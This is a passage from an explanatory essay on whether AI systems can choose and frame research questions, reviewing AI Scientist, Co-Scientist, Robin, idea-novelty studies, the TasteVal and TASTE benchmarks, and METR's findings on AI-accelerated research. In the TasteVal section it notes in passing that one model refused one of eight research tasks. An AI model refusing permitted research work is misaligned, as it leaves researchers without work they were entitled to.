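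The evidence that people already use AI to rank problems is somewhat better. Leech and colleagues note that the October results include 90 problems from a list of 500 top open problems, and that the ranking reflects how AI systems rate the problems' importance. But people posed those problems, and a model can learn from mathematicians' writing which ones are famous.

*A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) offers a reason to doubt that any such list could settle the matter. It contrasts two models of progress. On the checklist model, mathematics advances mainly by solving the problems that people have fairly recently designated as major. On the generative encounter model, progress is open-ended, and its direction depends partly on human purposes, desires and experience, which can change.

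The checklist model fits most of what AI achieved in mathematics in 2026 and makes progress easy to count, but it can't explain how problems get onto the list. The generative encounter model can, but it makes success much harder to measure because a new idea may change what people want from mathematics. If Kasirzadeh is right, a fixed reward for good definitions would become outdated even if mathematicians could agree on one today.

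Even if OpenAI did what the Mastodon post describes, the result would be weak evidence of taste. The model would start from a problem that a mathematician had already thought worth studying, and finding every related problem requires no choice among them. If the model found and solved 200 related problems and five mattered, the mathematician would still have to identify those five.

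## AI systems that choose their own research questions

A program that studies nature can run an experiment and use the result to choose its next question. Ross King's robot Adam did this with yeast genes in the 2000s. King's *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes how Adam picked experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about the genes, ran them with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. But people had decided that yeast genes were worth studying, and King thinks human scientists are still better at telling important questions from ones that are merely easy to answer.

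Newer systems run on language models, so one program can work on many subjects. They differ in how much of the question they choose.

### From an idea to a reviewed paper

The AI Scientist chooses more than most. Researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, Oxford and the University of British Columbia built it, and Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, describe how it works. The user names a subfield of machine learning, and the system then goes through four phases:

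1. It proposes research directions, each with a title, a reason to pursue it and a plan for experiments. It searches the literature and discards ideas that are too close to published work.
2. It writes and runs the code for the experiments. The more flexible of its two versions tries many variations in parallel, repairs some of those that crash and develops the most promising ones.
3. It writes a conference paper from its notes and graphs, and searches the literature again for work to cite.
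4. An automated reviewer writes five reviews of the paper and combines them into a decision.

In one run, The AI Scientist investigated whether slowing down the parts of a neural network that learn fastest would make the network rely less on shortcuts. For example, if most of the 7s in a set of handwritten digits are red, a network may learn to recognise the colour instead of the shape. To test the idea, the system made a set of misleadingly coloured digits, then added photographs of faces and birds. Researchers had assembled the bird photographs to study this same failure, so the system had found a new puzzle in an established line of work.

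In the version that starts from human-written code, the language model rates each of its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility. Before it runs any experiments, the system has no other measure of whether a question is worth asking.

Lu and colleagues tested the system on human reviewers, with the organisers' consent. They gave it the theme of a 2025 workshop on the limitations of deep learning, filtered its output at each stage and submitted three papers without editing them. The reviewers knew that some of the workshop's 43 submissions came from an AI, but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6 and would probably have been accepted if the researchers had not withdrawn it as planned. The other two fell short. The researchers judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

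The workshop accepted 70 per cent of submissions. If each of the three papers had a 70 per cent chance of acceptance, one or none would be accepted about 22 per cent of the time. Based on this result, the system could be as good as a typical workshop author or a good deal worse. Lu and colleagues list naive or underdeveloped ideas, faulty code and invented citations among the system's common failures.

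The automated reviewer accepts too many weak papers, which its overall accuracy does not show. On papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66 per cent, the same as that of human reviewers in an experiment at another conference. But it accepted 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17 per cent for the human reviewers, who more often turned down good papers. If 30 out of 100 papers deserved to get in, the automated reviewer would accept 25 of them and 36 of the others, while people would accept 14 of them and 12 of the others. A system that relied on this reviewer to choose its best work would therefore keep a lot of bad papers.

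The reviewer scored the papers higher with each new generation of language model, and the models used in the workshop test are now well out of date. Jeff Clune, one of the system's designers, hopes for communities of AI agents that build on one another's discoveries. In UBC Computer Science's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), he predicts that this will bring the next major scientific revolution. In their paper, he and his co-authors are more cautious, writing that it is unclear how far AI can produce ideas that resemble science's great conceptual leaps.

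### Goals from people, hypotheses from machines

Google's Co-Scientist starts from a goal that a scientist types in. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of AI agents that generate hypotheses, debate them in pairs, rank them with the Elo system from chess and revise the best ones. FutureHouse, an organisation that aims to automate scientific discovery, built a similar system called Robin, which also analyses experimental data. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes its first result, a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness.

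The table shows who chose what in the main laboratory tests. The first four rows are Co-Scientist's and the last is Robin's.

| Goal that people set | What the system chose | What people did next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia | 30 top-ranked candidates | Picked 5 to test | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Find leukaemia drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence | A ranked list | Picked 3 to test | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
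| Find targets for treating liver fibrosis (scarring) | Targets, and drugs that act on them | Picked 3 targets to test | 2 of 3 types of drug reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
| Explain how certain DNA elements spread among bacterial species | An explanation | Compared it with their own unpublished finding | It matched |
| Find a treatment for dry macular degeneration | The cell process to target, the drugs and the experiments | Ran the experiments | The glaucoma drug ripasudil worked best |

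The second leukaemia test shows how preliminary these results are. The successful drug, KIRA6, halved the viability of one line of leukaemia cells at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, while the same effect on the non-leukaemia cells used for comparison took 180. That gap is promising, but two other leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so the drug would have harmed the comparison cells before it worked on those lines. The idea was also not entirely new, because scientists had already studied KIRA6's target in this leukaemia, although not with this drug. Co-Scientist itself rated the idea's novelty as moderate.

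Vorinostat, one of the two successful drugs for liver fibrosis, is already approved as a cancer treatment. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that Co-Scientist also guided how the researchers tested its hypothesis.

The bacterial case is the most striking example of problem-solving. The DNA elements carry genes for antibiotic resistance, and biologists wanted to know how they had reached so many species. In two days, Co-Scientist proposed that the elements use the tails of different viruses to enter different bacteria. The biologists had already reached the same conclusion through experiments but hadn't published it. The biologists had also found the question, and they knew it had an answer.

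Robin had more freedom. FutureHouse named the disease, and Robin chose, based on the literature, to look for drugs that help certain cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. Staff tested ten molecules Robin suggested. Robin analysed the results, found one that worked and proposed an experiment to learn why. The experiment showed that the molecule increased the activity of a gene for a pump that removes fats from the cells. Robin then suggested a second set of drugs, which included ripasudil. In May 2026, Rodriques and colleagues reported that further tests in human retinal cells supported the findings, and that Robin had proposed another treatment that works through the cells' daily clock.

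So Robin found several questions while pursuing its goal, much as a theorem prover finds lemmas. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that Robin's makers do not consider the discovery a "move 37" moment. Nature Asia reports that the treatments still need preclinical and clinical trials, and that both teams designed their systems to work with a scientist. A newer system, *OpenScientist*, also starts from a scientist's written request and runs ten rounds of analysis by default.

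Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank Co-Scientist's answers against those of three ordinary language models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first, with an average position of 2.36. The average position in any ranking of four is 2.5, so its lead was small.

### A blind comparison with human ideas

These laboratory tests had no control group, so they don't show whether people would have suggested better drugs. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran a controlled comparison in their own field, natural language processing. They paid 49 researchers to write one research idea each. Every idea had to propose a new way of prompting a language model and address one of seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving mathematical reasoning. An agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same topics. A language model then rewrote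 all the ideas in one style, so that the writing would not reveal the source.

Seventy-nine researchers, 24 of whom had also written ideas, produced 298 blind reviews, scoring each idea from 1 to 10. For the last column of the table, one of the study's authors, rather than the agent, chose the best AI ideas.

| Average score | Human ideas | AI ideas | AI ideas chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
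| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI scored higher than humans on novelty, and the difference was statistically significant in all three of the researchers' tests. Humans scored slightly higher on feasibility, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The human writers did not submit their best ideas. Thirty-seven of the 49 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the whole group ranked their submissions in the top 43 per cent of ideas they had worked on. The reviewers often disagreed. Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group judged best and worst. The groups agreed 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for novelty and excitement,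 but hardly at all with their scores for feasibility.

The agent also repeated itself. It generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, but only about 200 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates, even though they had given it the titles of its earlier ideas and told it to avoid them. The share of new ideas kept falling as the agent went on, so running it for longer would have added little.

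### What happened when people carried out the ideas

A research idea can sound original and still fail. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea from the first study to carry out, within the topics they preferred. Forty-three finished, 19 with human ideas and 24 with AI ideas, after an average of 103 hours of work each. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the central method, and each wrote a short paper. Another 58 researchers then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

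| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' overall score fell by about two points, and the human ideas' by about 0.6. The AI ideas fell significantly further on all four measures. They finished below the human ideas on all four, but with only 43 projects, those final differences could be due to chance. Some become significant if each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent. The experiment therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

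Before the experiments, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Once they saw the results, they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. The AI also tended to propose studies that were too expensive to run. One plan excited reviewers because native speakers and cultural experts would judge a model's answers. The researcher who ran the study used a language model as the judge instead, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human evaluation. Researchers dropped human evaluation from six AI ideas in this way, and from no human ideas. Excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

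On most measures, an idea's score before the project was carried out only weakly predicted its score afterwards. This is a problem for training a model to choose good questions. Expert ratings of untested proposals are fairly cheap to collect, but a model trained on them would mostly learn which ideas sound exciting. Si and colleagues suggest training on the results of completed projects instead, which would cost far more. Their results cover only small projects on prompting, with ideas from a model that is now more than two years old.

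### Newer models and the habit of building bridges

In July 2026, Chen, Zhao and Cohan found that nine newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still produced a narrow range of ideas (*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*). They identified four to eight earlier works behind each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences, gave each model the titles and abstracts of those works, and asked for a new idea. Another language model then sorted the human and AI ideas by the reason for pursuing them and by the method. The study did not repeat the blind review.

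The most common reason given for the models' ideas was that two bodies of work needed connecting. It was given for 47 to 64 per cent of their ideas, depending on the model, and 12 per cent of the human ones. Combining existing methods was the main approach in 23 to 39 per cent of the models' ideas and 5 per cent of the human ones. The human papers more often explained or measured something, or examined a risk.

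Chen and colleagues measured the overall variety with normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p₇ log₂ p₇) ÷ log₂ 7

Here p₁ to p₇ are the shares of ideas in seven categories. H is 1 if the ideas are spread evenly and 0 if they all fall into one category. A researcher who put half of their ideas in one category and spread the rest evenly over the other six would score 0.82. For the reasons behind the ideas, the human papers scored 0.93 and the models between 0.55 and 0.76.

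The individual ideas often looked good. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas identified a precise obstacle slightly more often than the human papers did, according to the model that sorted them. A scientist who asked for one idea might never notice how narrow the range of ideas was, because this only becomes obvious across many requests.

Part of the difference may come from the instructions, because a model that is given several papers and asked to find gaps across them will try to connect them. The comparison also sets each model against thousands of authors, and any single author would look narrow in comparison. But the nine models came from five families and all leaned the same way, so using several of them would not restore the missing variety. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that AI is free of the confirmation biases that make whole scientific communities miss promising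 directions, but the comparison suggests that the models share a bias of their own.

### What scientists study once they use AI

AI can also narrow research by changing which problems people choose, even when it proposes no ideas itself. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites a study of 41.3 million research papers by Hao and colleagues (2026), in which scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers and received 4.84 times as many citations as those who did not. But AI adoption was also associated with a 4.63 per cent fall in the range of topics that scientists studied collectively, and a 22 per cent fall in their engagement with one another's work.

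The likely reason is that AI tools work best where data are plentiful. A biologist with a good program for predicting protein shapes has an incentive to move towards questions about shape. The biologist chooses those questions, and the program would have the same effect even if it couldn't propose any. So Hao and colleagues' results are evidence about what people do with a powerful tool, and they can't show whether a machine would choose problems well.

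The fall in the range of topics, less than 5 per cent, is small beside the threefold difference in output, some of which may arise because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. But each scientist gains from moving to a topic with plenty of data, while the loss of variety affects science as a whole, so individual scientists have little reason to resist the move.

Governments and companies also influence the choice of research questions. The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme, aims to double scientific productivity within ten years by putting AI agents into every stage of research. Jeannot argues that national security and industrial competition set its priorities. If so, even an AI scientist with excellent judgement might spend its time on questions that somebody else had chosen.

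### The battery problem

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, published in May 2026, argues that current systems are useful collaborators but cannot do natural science on their own. One main reason is that people select the problem before the software starts. Its running example is the search for a solid electrolyte, the material that ions pass through in a solid-state battery. An AI program can generate candidate materials with almost any property a scientist asks for, but somebody has to decide whether to ask for high conductivity, stability where the electrolyte meets other parts of the battery, or ease of manufacture. If the obstacle is manufacturing, finding better conductors will not produce a battery.

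The paper attributes some bad choices to the McNamara fallacy, which is measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant. Conductivity is a single number that a program can maximise, so it attracts attention whether or not it is what limits progress in the field.

Adding more software around a language model would not solve this, according to the paper. A critic agent can only choose among ideas the model has already produced. In one study it cites, the underlying model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success on scientific tasks, and the surrounding software for 1.5 per cent. Models also learn from published papers, which leave out most failed experiments and much of what experienced scientists know from laboratory work. If several groups tried a family of electrolytes and gave up on it without publishing, those failures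 would be missing from the model's training data.

Humans choose the problem for Co-Scientist and Robin. This is less true of the AI Scientist, which needs only a subfield. *The more you automate, the less you see* also leaves out choosing a problem when it divides the work of AI scientists into four stages, the first of which is generating hypotheses. But this is partly a decision about how to use the software. FutureHouse could ask Robin to pick a disease, and Robin would pick one. Many doctoral students also get their first problem from a supervisor, which doesn't mean they are unable to choose one.

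The argument about missing failures is stronger, because it gives a reason to expect a machine to choose badly. It also suggests that laboratories could record their failures for AI systems to learn from. In 2016, chemists trained a model on their unpublished failed reactions, and it predicted the conditions for making new compounds of one kind more accurately than experienced chemists did. The paper proposes a public register of AI hypotheses, and systems with a lasting memory of their beliefs and goals. It accepts that AI can work more independently in mathematics, where checking is quick, than in materials science, where an attempt to make a new material can take months and someone must then interpret the result.

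### Systems that can change the question

The scientists Kuhn described often found their questions in results that contradicted their expectations. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw five-fold symmetry in a metal alloy, which was impossible under the accepted rules of crystallography. Other scientists were hostile for years, and he received a Nobel Prize 29 years after the discovery. *Agentic AI Scientists* argues that a model trained on the literature of the time would probably have discarded the result. It also cites a 2025 experiment with simulated discoveries, in which language models could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

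Yang, Yin and Wu (2026), in *Discovery Foundation Models*, propose systems designed to deal with such anomalies. They describe an ordinary AI task as a package of five things:

Q = (P, R, G, T, V)

Current AI systems are usually given a problem, a way of representing it, a goal, a set of tools and a test of success, and they search for an answer within those limits. Yang and colleagues want a system that can revise the problem, the representation and the test of success when the evidence warrants it.

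Suppose an electrolyte conducts half as well as theory predicts. The theory may be wrong, but the sample may have had an unusual shape, the instrument may have been faulty, or an unmeasured impurity may have blocked the ions. A system of this kind would look for an experiment to distinguish these explanations, such as measuring a second sample of a different shape. If the shortfall remained, the system might add impurities to its description of the material and form a new question about them. If the shortfall disappeared, the system would drop the matter, which is also a useful result.

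Yang and colleagues outline a general design called Zetema and support part of it with a working laboratory system called GALILEO. GALILEO suggests biological targets for drugs and designs small proteins to act on them, which robots and people then make and test. Over five rounds, the results changed GALILEO's choice of targets, its explanations and its designs, and the researchers turned the lessons into a reusable design rule. This shows that a machine can revise its questions in response to experiments. However, all the questions were about developing treatments, and Yang and colleagues distinguish this result from their claims about a general discovery system.

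Another system, SAGA, can change its goal when early results suggest that the original one was unproductive, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences*. In the battery example, this could mean dropping conductivity as the goal after finding that every good conductor crumbles. The system needs a wider purpose, such as making a usable battery, to judge whether the original goal is worth pursuing.

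*Puzzles to Paradigms*, a survey by Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), sorts recent systems in which people and AI work together into puzzle-solving, "anomaly evaluation" and "paradigm-shift exploration". The last two names might suggest that the field has gone much further than it has. The second group consists mainly of programs that review papers or check whether ideas are new. These programs assess claims that somebody has already made, whereas Shechtman noticed an anomaly in his own measurements. The third group includes programs that look for ideas across distant fields, and its name describes what their designers hope the programs will do. Liang and colleagues warn that such systems may produce ideas that nobody can test.

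A fair test of how well an AI system frames research questions would use a laboratory's complete records, including its faulty readings. Researchers could take the records of a group that later made an unexpected discovery, cut them off just before anyone recognised it, and allow the system a few follow-up measurements. They would then count how many it used on the real anomaly and how many on anomalies caused by broken instruments. They would also need records from groups that found nothing, where the system should leave most of its measurements unused.

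## TasteVal, a test of judgement in AI research

A machine's judgement is easier to test in AI research than in biology, because many experiments on AI models finish within hours and a program can score the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) takes advantage of this to compare 20 language models with human experts. The paper defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. But Jaffe and Sherburn picked the problems themselves, so their test measures only how well a model designs experiments and learns from them.

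### One model plans and another programs

Each attempt at a task involves two AI models. The model under test, the Researcher, describes an experiment in words but can't write code or read the other model's code. The other model, the Coder, is always Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It writes the program, runs it and reports the results without suggesting what to try next. The Researcher reads the report and plans another experiment. An attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time, whichever comes first.

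Every Researcher works with the same Coder, so a model can't win by being a better programmer. Dividing the work this way doesn't seem to hurt models' performance, because Opus 4.8 did about equally well when it did both jobs itself.

TasteVal has eight tasks, on subjects such as choosing training data and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models can't learn the answers, but they published a similar, unused task. In that task, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score is the model's average error in predicting good-quality text, with every language counting equally. The pool has 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. If each language gets an equal share of about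 55.5 million tokens, the model will train on the Zulu pages between four and five times. The Researcher has to find out whether so much repetition helps, and whether to remove spam and cookie notices when that leaves even less Zulu.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to read about the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same Coder and budgets as the models and without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Each model made six attempts per task, and its score is the average over all of them. The expert baseline is instead the best human attempt at each task, so it is harder to beat than a typical expert would be.

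### Measuring taste in hours of computing

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares the computing time that the expert and the model needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours ÷ model's GPU-hours

A GPU-hour is one hour of computing on one GPU, a chip such as the H100. If the expert needed 20 GPU-hours to reach a score and the model needed 10, the multiplier is 20 ÷ 10 = 2. Two attempts rarely finish with the same score, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare the GPU-hours each took to reach the weaker attempt's final score. If a model uses all 40 hours and ends with a score that the expert had passed after 10, its multiplier is 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25.

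Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.30. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, most of which was salary. The 95 per cent interval for the multiplier runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so Opus 5.5 could be barely more efficient than the best expert or more than four times as efficient. The interval is wide because there are few tasks (Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight) and a model's multiplier can vary widely between them. Jaffe and Sherburn combine the tasks with a geometric mean, so a model that scored 20 on one task and 0.25 on another would average about 2.2, despite being much worse than the expert on the second.

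### Why efficiency took off and final results did not

Until December 2025, the compute multiplier of the best models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled about every three months (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.0 months). Jaffe and Sherburn also scored each model's final result, regardless of how much computing it took, on a scale where a deliberately simple solution gets 0 and the expert's final result gets 1. These scores doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no statistically significant change of pace.

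| Model | Compute multiplier | Final result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |

From GPT-5.2 to Opus 5.5, the multiplier rose about eightfold while the final result rose by about 60 per cent. The multiplier can rise much faster than the final result because progress slows during an attempt. Suppose that, near the expert's level, each doubling of computing time adds 0.12 to the score. A model that is twice as efficient as the expert reaches a score of 1 after 20 hours, then uses the remaining 20 hours to reach 1.12. A model that is four times as efficient reaches 1 after 10 hours and finishes at 1.24. Its multiplier is twice as high, but its final result is only 11 per cent better. Opus 5.5's two scores fit this rate of improvement quite well.

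The test found no significant break in final results, but it doesn't rule one out. The p-value was 0.12, and the most likely date for a break was the same December release of GPT-5.2. With so few models, the test could miss a modest acceleration.

The multiplier matters to a company that is short of chips, because a researcher with twice the taste gets the same result in half the time. The final results are a better measure of whether AI finds things that experts would miss, and on these Opus 5.5 is only 14 per cent ahead of the best human attempts. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks so that the best possible score is far above what experts achieve. So neither the people nor the models were close to the limit, and the remaining improvement may require ideas that neither had.

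### What a fixed problem leaves untested

TasteVal can't show whether a model would have noticed a problem, preferred it to others or realised that it wasn't worth solving. Einstein used these abilities in 1907, and Pavlov used them with his dogs.

A model can still overturn assumptions about how to solve the problem. In the published example, it could find that the languages shouldn't get equal shares, that some messy text is better than none, or that a particular order of pages beats a random one. It can repeat pages, cut them up and use other AI models to rank them. But it can't change the design of the language model or translate German pages into Zulu, though a researcher with so little Zulu text might well want to try translation. It also has to accept that the average error over nine languages is the right thing to reduce. If a field were measuring the wrong thing, a model could score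 very well without anyone discovering the mistake.

Jaffe and Sherburn checked how original the solutions were. They had Claude Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes:

- **Tuned:** the solution follows an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings.
- **Composed:** it combines published components in a way that nobody had published.
- **Modified:** it changes the structure of at least one component.
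- **Invented:** at least one component is new to the literature.

None of the 540 counted as invented, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts. Most solutions from attempts with a multiplier below 0.5 were tuned, and most above that were composed. But the experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20 per cent were tuned, 72 per cent composed and 8 per cent modified. The result therefore shows that models and people both mostly do normal science when they have 40 hours on one chip and a clear score to improve, not that models are less inventive than people.

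### Five kinds of work in an AI laboratory

Designing experiments is only part of what researchers at a leading AI company do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses a scheme from the research group Epoch AI that divides the work into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Sorting the work by who sets the goal and how soon somebody can check the result helps show where AI might struggle.

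| Kind of work | Who fixes the goal | How soon someone can check the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning | A person, who names a number to improve | Minutes or hours |
| Debugging | A person, who knows what the program should do | Usually when the program next runs |
| Designing experiments | A person, but the researcher chooses the steps | Hours to weeks |
| Choosing what to measure | The researcher | Months, once it is clear whether the measure predicts anything useful |
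| Choosing a research direction | The researcher | Often years |

AI is very good at **tuning**. According to a summary by Winsome Marketing, Claude Mythos Preview made a piece of research code run 52 times as fast in an internal test at Anthropic, while a skilled person takes four to eight hours to make it about 4 times as fast. Newer models have continued to improve. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to speed up a program for training models. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports that people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight. The trial compares two AI models, so it doesn't show how much either helps compared with working without AI.

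**Debugging.** The best evidence is that OpenAI's researchers now ask each other for help less often. Several teams had held office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and OpenAI doesn't know of another human-run channel that took over the questions. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. People still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

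Such counts of activity exaggerate how much AI contributes to research. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adopted in May 2026, and engineers there were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold figure overstates the gain. In a survey of technical staff by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much AI had multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2. Even these estimates are self-reported, and METR gives reasons to think they may be too high.

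**Designing experiments.** TasteVal provides the most careful measurement, and a project at Anthropic in April 2026 supports the same conclusion. People chose a problem in AI safety and a way to score the results, and Claude proposed and tested hypotheses without step-by-step instructions. Claude scored 97 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for human researchers.

Models have weaknesses here. The strongest experts in TasteVal first ran the same experiment several times to see how much the score varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. The experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt and usually changed one thing at a time. Opus 5.5 proposed about 24, and Fable 5.1 often put several training runs into one experiment, which made the model less likely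 to abandon an idea halfway through.

Models are also improving only slowly at predicting experimental results. The baseline forecast is that each score will equal the previous one, and random variation sets a minimum error for any forecast. The best models have closed about half the gap between the baseline's error and that minimum. At the current pace, they would close 90 per cent of it in late 2030. So much of the gain in efficiency probably comes from reacting well to results, and less from predicting them.

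**Choosing what to measure.** The evidence for AI is much weaker here. In one task for METR's November update on AI capabilities, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had models design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They design such tests for a living and may have high standards, but the models' complete failure is still striking compared with the results on tuning.

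Jaffe and Sherburn tested the same ability in another way on four of their tasks, by no longer telling the Researcher how they calculated the score and removing the data for checking its progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, either drop could be due to chance. The experts had worked with the scoring information, so nobody knows how much worse they would have done without it. Both models made their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 5.0 often built them from public data that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly reused part of its training data, and the results often predicted its real score badly. The newer model was better at working out how to measure a goal, although Jaffe and Sherburn had still chosen the goal.

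### Who chooses the direction

OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. In September 2026 it announced that it had built an automated "research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. Very little of the text its agents produced was high-level planning. This is weak evidence on its own that people set the direction, because an agent could write one sentence that settles months of programming.

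An outside investigation of Anthropic found a similar division of labour. Between August and October 2026, METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. According to Globaia, most of the gain came from AI helping researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described "signs of life". Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent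 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

AI can make a laboratory much faster even if people still choose what it works on. Suppose researchers spend 10 per cent of their time deciding what to work on, and AI makes everything else five times as fast. Work that used to take 100 days now takes 28 (10 for decisions and 18 for the rest), so the laboratory moves about 3.6 times as fast. But decisions now take up 36 per cent of the time, so any further speed-up depends more on them. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the bottleneck.

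The most direct test of whether models can judge research directions is *TASTE*, which is separate from TasteVal despite the similar name. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better, counting an answer as correct if it matched the preference of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 was right on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. The uncertainty for each model is about 10 percentage points either way, so most models' scores were consistent with guessing.

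Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different questions, scoring 69 per cent. Comparing such proposals is closer to choosing a problem than comparing two approaches to one question is. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models judging two proposals on the same question paid too much attention to how well each one answered it. They think future models could do as well as people.

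It is unclear how much closing that gap would prove. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so the test doesn't show whether a model would recognise an unusually original idea from a person. The researchers agreed with one another only 53 per cent of the time at first. Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs, then kept only strong preferences with a large difference in scores, which leaves out the choices that divide experts. Nobody had carried out the proposals, either. In a separate study where researchers carried out human and AI ideas about prompting, the earlier ratings only weakly predicted the results. On TASTE, a model that correctly favoured a direction most researchers wrongly dismissed would lose marks.

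## How AI research changed direction between 2012 and 2024

AI researchers have often dismissed directions that later succeeded. Between 2012 and 2024, the field changed direction four times. Researchers adopted deep neural networks for recognising images, replaced the main language models with transformers, began spending far more on each model, and then trained models to reason at length before answering.

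### The image contest of 2012

Most computer vision researchers used to believe that people had to design vision systems by hand. Programmers decided which edges and textures a system should measure, and the system learned only how to combine the measurements. A neural network learns what to measure from labelled examples. In a 2017 prologue to *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks. The reviewers thought such a paper gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Many researchers had also concluded that networks with many layers were too hard to train.

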